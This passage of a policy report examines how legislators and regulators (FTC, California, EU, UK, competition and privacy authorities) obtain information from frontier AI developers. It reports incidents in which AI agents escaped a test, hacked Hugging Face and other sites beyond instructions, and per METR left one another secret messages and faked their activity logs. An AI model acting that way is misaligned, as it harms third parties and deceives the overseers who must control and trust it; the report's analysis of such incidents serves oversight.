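Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

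Its letter of 30 October withholds all 30 records it found, 60 pages in total, but an index describes each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that include national security.
- Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared to receive a model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September.
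- The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework.

The emails support Conner's case more than any of the administration's public statements do. The government was clearing named customers by 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed the partners and officials approved them. The draft order is weak evidence that the government has the power to require this, because a president cannot create legal authority by claiming it in an order.

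The public has also lost a source of test results. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carry out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

These exemptions do not bind Congress, so a committee could demand the seven-page framework in January. The White House would probably claim executive privilege over some of the records, but the emails to companies would be harder to protect, because OpenAI and Google may have copies that a committee could subpoena.

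Congress could also replace the arrangement. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory, with penalties for companies that refuse, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. This would give the government more formal power, but companies would know what the law required of them.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

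On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it publicly disclosed their role the next day. The following account of the reporting rules assumes that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July.

| Regime | Who would receive a report, and by when | Was one due? | Did OpenAI file one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office, by 25 July under the code | Arguably, if the rules covered the models involved | None is public |
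| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, by 4 August | No, according to the office, though this is open to argument | None is public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | No | Not applicable |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet in force | No | Not applicable |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | No | Not applicable |

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but this incident was unusual because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company without anyone telling them to.

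The difficulty is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena examine its four categories, which the New York and Illinois laws share. Three require at least a bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

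In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the breach met each part of this definition. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI or simply using every available means to finish their task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably fell outside its design. Catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach fell far short of the statute's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

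Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave the office's view, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The catastrophic risk requirement is also slightly easier to meet than it looks, because the statute's definition expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could contribute to harm on that scale. A lawyer for the state could now credibly argue that OpenAI should have reported the breach. The company could reply that it reasonably relied on the office's view, at least from 10 August, although any reporting deadline had passed by then.

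According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies therefore do not have to report near misses in those categories, although near misses are often the most useful incidents to learn about. A company may also have to work out how dangerous an event was before it knows whether to report it, even though reports are meant to help the state find that out.

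Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own without a user's request or when a developer's controls failed critically, and the breach fits both descriptions. However, the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same objection. The bill's yearly audits might have made more difference if an auditor had noticed the weak monitoring before July.

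OpenAI's position is weaker under the EU rules. The code it signed requires it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days, although the act's own list of serious incidents does not mention hacking and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. OpenAI's best argument would be that the rules did not cover the models involved. One was unreleased, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was probably not yet on sale in Europe when the attack began, because OpenAI had restricted its launch at the White House's request. The Commission's view that a model's life starts with training would count against that argument.

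Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing. The Commission could confirm whether it did without revealing the contents, and a member of the European Parliament could ask it to do so. If OpenAI did not report the incident, the Commission would have to decide whether to act on something that happened two weeks before its enforcement powers began.

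Since no authority publicly required a report, everyone else relied on what OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the breach, which are among the first things a regulator would ask about. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving authorities the power to investigate after a serious incident and to require reports about unreleased models. To limit the burden, they would let a company file a short notice while it deals with the emergency and a fuller account later.

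OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI loses little by asking now that it has disclosed the breach, and stronger rules would bind its competitors too. The request will be easier to judge once the legislature proposes a definition that would have covered the first warning signs in May.

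California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September without waiting for a new law. At the start of October, his office subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and the risks they pose (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By 16 November Bonta had sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). If OpenAI's first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the logs it refused to give House Democrats.

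## Competition, consumer and privacy regulators

Much of the binding scrutiny of OpenAI and Google comes from laws that were not written for frontier AI. Competition, consumer and privacy authorities can demand a company's internal records, and can fine it or take it to court if it refuses. They have used these powers to ask both firms about training data, business deals and decisions to hold back a model. But each authority must relate its questions to the harm its own law covers, which is rarely the risk that a model might attack someone or escape its developer's control.

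### The Federal Trade Commission's two tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. It can act against deceptive business practices, which mislead consumers about something important to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has two main ways to get information from a company.

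| | Civil investigative demand | Section 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To investigate a suspected violation | To study an industry, with no particular violation in mind |
| What the company must supply | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | A written report that answers the FTC's questions |
| What follows a refusal | The FTC asks a federal judge to order compliance | A court order and daily penalties |
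| What the public usually sees | Nothing, unless the FTC brings or settles a case | A staff report without the companies' confidential details |

Unlike a congressional committee, the FTC can ask a judge to enforce its demands without anyone else's approval.

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about ChatGPT to find out whether the company had mishandled people's data or harmed their reputations, for instance through false statements by the chatbot. The FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The subjects included how OpenAI trained its models and assessed their risks, as Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) explains. The Washington Post, which published the leaked demand, reported that the FTC also asked OpenAI to list the times it had held back a model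 because of safety risks.

That last request resembles Senator Richard Blumenthal's question to OpenAI in September 2026, when he was still trying to learn which safety recommendations the company had rejected. The public has seen only the FTC's questions, but if OpenAI answered them fully, the agency has had part of the history of the company's release decisions since 2023. More than three years later, the FTC has announced no charges or settlement and has not said that it closed the investigation.

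Critics of the FTC also used the leak against it. A letter to its chair, Lina Khan, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), cited the demand as evidence that the agency meant to police AI aggressively without explicit authority from Congress. Regulators who apply old laws to AI will keep facing this objection. It is weak when the FTC is investigating whether a product deceived its users, as it has done in other industries, and stronger when the agency asks about harms that no consumer has yet suffered.

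In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI partnerships. The FTC staff report of January 2025 covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. According to the FTC's summary, the three deals had involved more than $20 billion of investment. Staff warned that such deals could lock developers into one cloud provider and deprive start-ups of computing power and skilled workers. They also found that the cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information about their partners that others might not have, so a committee that cannot get information from OpenAI could try asking Microsoft.

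The report prints the FTC's questions in an appendix but redacts commercial details, which makes it harder to tell what the agency learned. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in part from the report three days before he became the FTC's chairman (Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Under Ferguson, the commission voted 3–0 in September 2025 to send section 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including Alphabet and OpenAI. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, make money from users' engagement, and use what people tell the chatbots. These questions come closer to requesting raw test results than anything in the partnership study, although they concern harm to children rather than models' hacking ability. No report on companions was public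 by early December 2026, which is not unusual, since the FTC's study of social media companies took almost four years.

### The FTC's investigation of rogue agents

The FTC's current investigation is the closest any consumer regulator has come to examining frontier AI safety. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed that their agents had gone beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites.

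On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long, two and a half times the length of the one in 2023. It covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). House Democrats had asked OpenAI for much of the same material in August and received mostly links to public documents, but the company cannot simply decline the FTC's demand.

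The FTC is also seeking sworn testimony, and on 26 October it sent demands to Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, individuals at other AI companies received them too. The spokesperson did not name anyone. FTC lawyers question such witnesses in private and can show them the company's own documents, so they should learn more than legislators, who have five minutes each. The FTC has not said publicly whether it has sent Google any demand in this investigation.

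The FTC could use this power to pursue a company that the White House dislikes more vigorously than one it favours, and outsiders would find that hard to detect while the demands stay confidential. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, and Anthropic has told investors that it expects the government to keep scrutinising it disproportionately. However, the incidents were serious enough to justify an investigation under any administration.

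If the FTC proves or settles a case, it can bind a company for years. In 2011 Google agreed to 20 years of independent privacy assessments to settle charges that it had deceived users of Buzz, a social network. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete pictures it had kept improperly and the algorithms it had built with them. A similar order to delete a frontier model could be extremely costly for its developer, though the FTC would first have to connect the model to an unfair or deceptive practice.

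State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and have gone to court sooner. On the day the FTC sent its demands, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The complaints also cover more than the chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competing products lack.

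### Google's search monopoly and its AI products

Google has faced its most demanding scrutiny under competition law. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search through exclusive deals that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department had sued in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. By the time Mehta chose remedies, chatbots were competing with search engines to answer people's questions. He wanted to ensure that Google's dominance "does not carry over into the GenAI space", as he wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

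Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts how Google distributes its products and makes it help competitors:

- Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, or pay them to keep a rival's chatbot off their devices.
- An agreement that makes Google Search or Gemini the default in a browser must expire after a year.
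- Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index, and data about users' behaviour, at marginal cost.
- It must offer them its search results under five-year licences, for up to 40 per cent of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that.

OpenAI stands to gain from this. Mehta named it, along with Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a company that would have no difficulty renewing its status as a qualified competitor each year. The main effect on frontier AI may therefore be to transfer data from one leading developer to another.

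The judgment has little bearing on what either company's models can do. The plaintiffs wanted it to cover any product that used generative AI. Mehta thought this would include unrelated features of Gmail and Google Photos, so he limited the definition to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. The Gemini app fits this definition, but a specialised coding agent or a model that Google uses only for its own research probably does not. In the section on sharing users' data, he also exempted trade secrets, including finished language models ("post-trained LLMs").

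Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and is due to last six years, but both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the whole decision, and argues in particular that it should not have to supply data to OpenAI, which has no general search engine (AppleInsider). The government wants stronger remedies and has asked the appeals court to reverse the part of the judgment that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

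A central question in the appeal is whether AI will weaken Google's monopoly or extend it. Mehta was lenient partly because he thought chatbots might transform search. Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, told the appeals court in August that profits from the monopoly had paid for Google's AI, including its purchase of DeepMind. According to the trade publication PPC Land, they also argued that Google profits even when a rival wins, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells computing power to OpenAI. They point out that Apple chose Gemini in January 2026 to power Siri, which looks much like the old search deals. However, tens of millions of people now ask a chatbot things they would once have typed into Google, and many of them use ChatGPT. The appeals court can decide the case without predicting who will win, because Mehta considered AI when choosing the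 remedy and did not use it to excuse the monopoly.

### British and European competition cases

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google, which handles more than 90 per cent of British searches, "strategic market status" in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on Google and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. It is not a finding that Google has broken the law. The designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep Gemini's exclusion under review.

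This boundary makes sense in competition law, because Gemini did not dominate the market for assistants. It is arbitrary for a legislator interested in safety, because Google can run closely related models on both sides of it. The CMA can require a designated company to carry out a specified test and report the results, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. But the CMA could use this power to check, for example, whether AI Overviews treats publishers fairly, not whether the underlying model can write malware. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews while still appearing in ordinary search results.

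The European Commission is investigating the same grievance. On 9 December 2025 it opened a competition case into whether Google uses publishers' articles for its AI features without fair payment, and without letting them refuse unless they give up search traffic. The case also covers YouTube, which requires people who upload videos to let Google train AI on them but forbids competing developers to do the same. The Commission can demand internal documents about what Google trained its models on and why it designed publishers' controls as it did. It has no deadline for a decision. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $40 billion on Alphabet's 2025 revenue. That is more than three times the maximum under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

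### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had not explained what it did with the data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

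The Garante then listed the changes OpenAI would have to make. Within a month the company had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante obtained these changes without a new law or a hearing. ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April.

The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty, partly for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign telling Italians how ChatGPT uses their data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine while it heard OpenAI's challenge, and annulled it in March 2026. The Garante's early success therefore owed more to OpenAI's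 wish to return to a large market than to any penalty that survived in court.

A repeat is less likely because OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland in 2024. The Irish authority now leads on complaints about the company under EU privacy law, as it already did for Google. In September 2024 the authority opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks of training PaLM 2, an earlier language model. Developers write these assessments internally before training, so an authority that reads one can learn what the developer knew at the start.

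### What these regulators do not examine

None of these authorities is responsible for finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and none routinely examines internal deployment. If Google trained a model with dangerous hacking skills and used it only to write its own software, the CMA would have no role and Mehta's judgment would not apply, because the model would not be a search product. The European Commission might ask which publishers' articles Google had trained it on. A privacy authority could ask about personal data in the training material even if Google never released the model, but it would have no reason to test the model's hacking skills.

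The FTC could get further, but only indirectly, and only if the company had made claims that covered the model. If Google had told customers that it tightly controlled all its models, and internal records showed otherwise, the FTC could call that deception. Published safety frameworks might count as such claims, at least where consumers relied on them.

Unfairness is a better basis for a case when a model has already done damage. The FTC has long treated careless data security as an unfair practice, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. Some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 involved medical and financial data, so the FTC could argue that the company's failure to contain its agents injured the people whose data was involved. It would struggle to argue this about an agent that escaped but harmed no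 one, or about a capability that nobody had misused. The FTC may well collect OpenAI's incident logs this winter, but its lawyers will read them for evidence of harm to consumers.

### How company records reach Congress

The FTC must generally keep confidential what companies give it under compulsion, but under the FTC Act this duty does not prevent disclosure to either chamber of Congress or to congressional committees. If a committee asks for material that a company has marked confidential, the FTC must notify the company. In the 1970s Ashland Oil sued unsuccessfully to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural gas reserves, which it regarded as trade secrets.

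The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 could not use this rule because they were not acting for a committee. From January, however, a Democratic committee chair could ask the FTC for OpenAI's answers to both the 2023 and the 2026 demands. The FTC might reply that disclosure would endanger an open investigation, but that excuse would be less convincing for the 2023 answers unless the FTC said that case was still open. A White House that wanted to protect a company could also encourage the FTC to delay.

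More simply, the committee could ask OpenAI for a copy of everything it has given the FTC. The company's lawyers will already have found the documents and checked them for privileged material, so OpenAI could hardly complain that the request was burdensome. If it refused, the committee could subpoena documents it knew to exist. The committee would also benefit from the FTC's work in choosing what to ask, though it would still have to ask its own questions about capabilities and internal deployment.

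### Court records and securities filings

Lawsuits make company records available to Congress and the public. Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, usually under a confidentiality order. Much of what the lawyers then use in open court becomes public.

The search case showed how much such proceedings can reveal about AI. In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee complained that Google would not say which user data it had trained its models on. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, had to answer questions about training data under oath before Judge Mehta. He confirmed that when publishers opted out of AI training, Google's search division could still use their articles to train AI for search. The lawyer questioning him already had an internal document showing that honouring the opt-outs had removed about half of a collection of 160 billion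 tokens, the fragments of text that models learn from. The European Commission's case, which began in December 2025, centres on a closely related issue.

OpenAI was not a party to the case, but it also disclosed some of its plans. Nick Turley, its head of product for ChatGPT, testified that Google's search results "would be helpful now", while Google's data would help OpenAI build its own index over time (Justice Department trial slides). He also said OpenAI was years away from answering 80 per cent of queries with its own search technology. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be frank, because it wanted the judge to give it the data. It will be much less forthcoming about safety in the states' lawsuits, where it is the defendant.

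Court records are less useful because they arrive late. About four and a half years passed between the government's complaint about search and Collins's testimony, and a frontier model usually becomes obsolete in much less time. A settlement can also keep most of the evidence private.

Securities filings are faster and come at fixed times. Public companies must disclose to investors anything important to their business, and investors can sue if a filing misleads them. Microsoft's accounts gave outsiders one of their best early views of OpenAI's finances. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Analysts inferred that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion in those three months, and no legislature had obtained a comparable figure.

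When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in October 2026, it warned investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Curi reported. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list even unlikely risks. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic took the investigation seriously, but not that it expected to redesign its models.

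OpenAI must publish a similar document before it lists. The draft it filed in June 2026 is confidential for now but must become public at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the shares to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission normally publishes its staff's questions about the drafts, and the company's replies, some weeks after the listing. A committee could compare the risks OpenAI describes to investors with what it told legislators about the same incidents.

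## Legislative inquiry and regulation compared

Legislators, regulators and state officials have all sought information from frontier developers, but their powers to get it differ greatly.

| Instrument | Who may start it | What it reaches | Deadline | Penalty for refusing | Does the public see the result? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from minority members of Congress | Any member | Whatever the company chooses to provide | Set by the senders, but not binding | None | Only if one side publishes it | No |
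| Congressional subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Testimony and documents that bear on possible legislation | Set in the subpoena; a court fight can add a year or more | Contempt, with up to a year in prison, or a court order to comply | If the committee publishes it | No |
| UK select committee summons | The committee | People in Britain and papers they hold | Set in the summons | Contempt, which in practice means a reprimand | Usually | No |
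| EU information request | The European Commission | Documents and information about general-purpose models | Set in the request | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Rarely | Not by itself, but the Commission can separately order a withdrawal |
| US state law (California's SB 53) | Nobody; the duties apply automatically | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | For an incident, 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | No |
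| FTC demand | The FTC | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony about possible harm to consumers | Set in the demand | A court order to comply | Rarely, unless the FTC brings or settles a case | Not by itself, but a later order or settlement could restrict a product |

California's law requires developers to report serious enough incidents even if nobody has asked about them. The other five instruments depend on somebody deciding to ask and knowing enough to ask a useful question.

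### Is inquiry enough?

People who would rather not create a new regulator can argue that legislative inquiry is enough. Their argument holds only if committees can ask for anything, companies answer truthfully and in time, members can judge the answers, and exposure changes what companies do.

Committees can ask about nearly anything, but their power to compel answers is more limited. Most members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI in 2026 could not subpoena it, and British MPs cannot summon an engineer who stays in San Francisco. Even a committee with full powers cannot demand a record it has no reason to think exists. In June 2026, for example, no legislator knew to ask about the covert messages OpenAI's agents were posting.

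No legislature has publicly shown that OpenAI or Google lied to it about frontier AI. Omissions and delays are more common. OpenAI answered House Democrats a week late and without the logs they wanted, and Google would not tell Australian senators which user data it had trained on. An executive can also mislead a committee without lying. OpenAI did not find two of its critical incidents until months after they happened, and an executive could have denied them in good faith in the meantime.

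Legislators often lack the time and training to judge technical answers. The House of Commons Library, which provides MPs with research, published an introduction called *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) the day before the business committee questioned four companies in an hour. MPs who read it would have learned that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Committees can hire help, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights did when it appointed Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science, to advise its AI inquiry. A committee that wanted to read agents' logs would also need engineers, but hiring them would cost little compared with setting up a new regulator.

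Public exposure changes a company's conduct when outsiders can see that conduct and the company has something to lose. Google took Gemma off one website within two days of a senator's letter, and anyone could check that it was gone. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms after public criticism in 2024, and former employees could confirm the change. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it kept its promise to provide computing power for safety. Exposure has the least effect on internal deployment, because a model used only inside the company has no customers who might leave.

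The argument for relying on inquiry fails mainly because companies control what they disclose. Extra staff and a majority would help a committee, but would not reveal incidents the company had missed or kept quiet about. Inquiry works best when a committee asks for a specific fact, the company knows the answer, and refusing would harm the company more than answering.

### Routine checks and fire alarms

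Political scientists have long debated whether legislatures should look for problems or wait for complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) tried to explain why Congress seemed to neglect its supervision of government agencies by distinguishing two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations of legislative goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

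McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who seemed to neglect oversight were rationally choosing fire alarms over patrols. Patrols take up time on decisions that bother nobody, and they miss violations that people care about because they only sample an agency's work. When legislators respond to a complaint, they can take credit for helping, while other people do much of the work of finding the problem.

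Legislators tend to question AI companies after someone raises an alarm. Their letters to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 followed a break-in that the victim had announced. Google has received fewer letters about frontier safety, which may mean that its models are better contained or only that nobody has raised an alarm about them.

The theory is less useful as advice for overseeing private firms than for overseeing agencies. Congress creates agencies and gives them goals, so a complainant can say that an agency has departed from its goals. Congress has given OpenAI no comparable instructions about how to test a model, and conduct that alarms an engineer may be legal. Congress can also cut an agency's budget or change its mandate, whereas a committee that receives a convincing complaint about a company can only publicise the complaint, refer it to somebody with more power or propose a law.

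Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, also requires somebody who can notice the problem. People affected by an agency's decision usually know about it, and American law requires agencies to publish many of their decisions. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the attack, but a patient whose medical data an AI agent has read may never find out. When a company uses a model only internally, its own employees may be the only people able to complain. Waiting for complaints is also much riskier when the first serious accident could be irreversible.

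These differences are a reason for some routine checks on frontier developers, though legislators need not carry them out themselves. The yearly audits that Illinois will require are what McCubbins and Schwartz call police patrols. Laws can also create what they call fire alarms, by protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports. Their theory applies more directly under such laws, because the legislature would be supervising a public authority that it had created and given goals.

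### Is regulation better?

The case for regulation is that regulators have standing access to information, technical staff to interpret it, and sanctions to enforce their demands, though this is much truer of some regulators than others.

The European Commission has strong standing access because it can examine models directly, while California's Office of Emergency Services sees only what developers send it.

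Different bodies often hold the technical expertise and the legal power. In Britain, AISI has the specialists but cannot compel companies to cooperate. In California, the office that receives incident reports also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and it formed a view on whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable before METR had published its findings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report has separate sections on the resources and the technical expertise of Britain's existing regulators.

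Sanctions differ even more. Alphabet's maximum fine under the EU rules would be about $12 billion. California's $1 million penalty is roughly what Alphabet earns in 80 seconds, so a company would probably worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity. No authority has yet fined OpenAI or Google under a law written for frontier models.

Regulation also has five common criticisms to answer.

A captured regulator serves the companies it is meant to control. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that this could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lacked technical knowledge came to rely on a small group of industry experts. The UK government's response quotes the committee's proposed remedies, which were to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to strengthen governance and transparency in the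 responsible department and in AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

In September 2026, in a letter to the AI minister published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step aside from particular decisions. ARIA is not a regulator, but a British AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

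The Lords committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, a summary by the technology law society SCL. It therefore did not conclude that Britain should avoid regulating. Select committees are also open to influence, since they rely on companies to explain the technology, but they at least question witnesses in public, where others can see what the companies are asking for.

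Regulation is more secretive than legislative inquiry. The public sees little of what companies give the EU's AI Office or the FTC, and the White House has not even published its framework for reviewing models. Regulators have to protect trade secrets and details of attacks, but they could usually still publish how many incidents each company has reported.

Regulators sometimes intervene quickly, but they are slow to punish. Italy's privacy authority took ten days to act against ChatGPT after a data leak, whereas the FTC has been investigating OpenAI for more than three years without announcing a result. Inquiries also vary in speed. The business committee reported about five weeks after its hearing, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights took 14 months over its AI inquiry and acknowledged that "no report can keep pace" with the technology. If a dangerous model is about to be released,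 how quickly an authority can use its emergency powers matters much more than how long it takes to impose a fine.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee estimates this would be worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. A rule that seriously delayed the use of AI across the economy would therefore be expensive. A rule about testing new frontier models would cause far less delay, because businesses could keep using the models already on sale.

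Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, called a House of Lords debate in June 2026 to press for an AI bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026). He denied that Britain had to choose between regulation and innovation. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, argued against a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth.

Small developers have more reason to fear regulation than Google does, because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to handle compliance. A member of the Lords committee made this point in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The member supported mandatory tests but urged ministers not to exclude smaller companies or restrict open-source work. California and New York avoid much of the problem by exempting smaller developers from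 most duties.

Precise rules go out of date fastest. The EU and California identify the models they cover by how much computation was used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Within a year of the California law's passage, its definition of a critical safety incident was also a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach. By contrast, the FTC is investigating rogue agents under a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that Congress passed in 1938. A broad law lasts longer, but companies are less sure in advance what it requires. A legislature can get some durability and some certainty by writing a broad duty into the statute and letting a regulator update the details, as New York's new office will be able to do.

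Of these criticisms, secrecy and capture seem the most serious, because a captured regulator working in private could look successful for years. Better drafting can reduce slowness and outdated definitions. The cost depends largely on whether the rules apply to a few very large developers or to everyone who uses AI.

### What British MPs concluded about voluntary cooperation

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, is the clearest recent judgement by a legislative committee on whether voluntary cooperation is enough. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so its criticism of the government carries more weight than an opposition group's would. The committee praises AISI's work and credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible, but concludes that cooperation alone leaves ten gaps.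 Most of these are beyond any committee's power to fill.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could a committee fill it without a new law? |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly; it can propose them, but companies need not accept them |
| Statutory powers to obtain models | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly; experts can advise it, but only on what the company shares |
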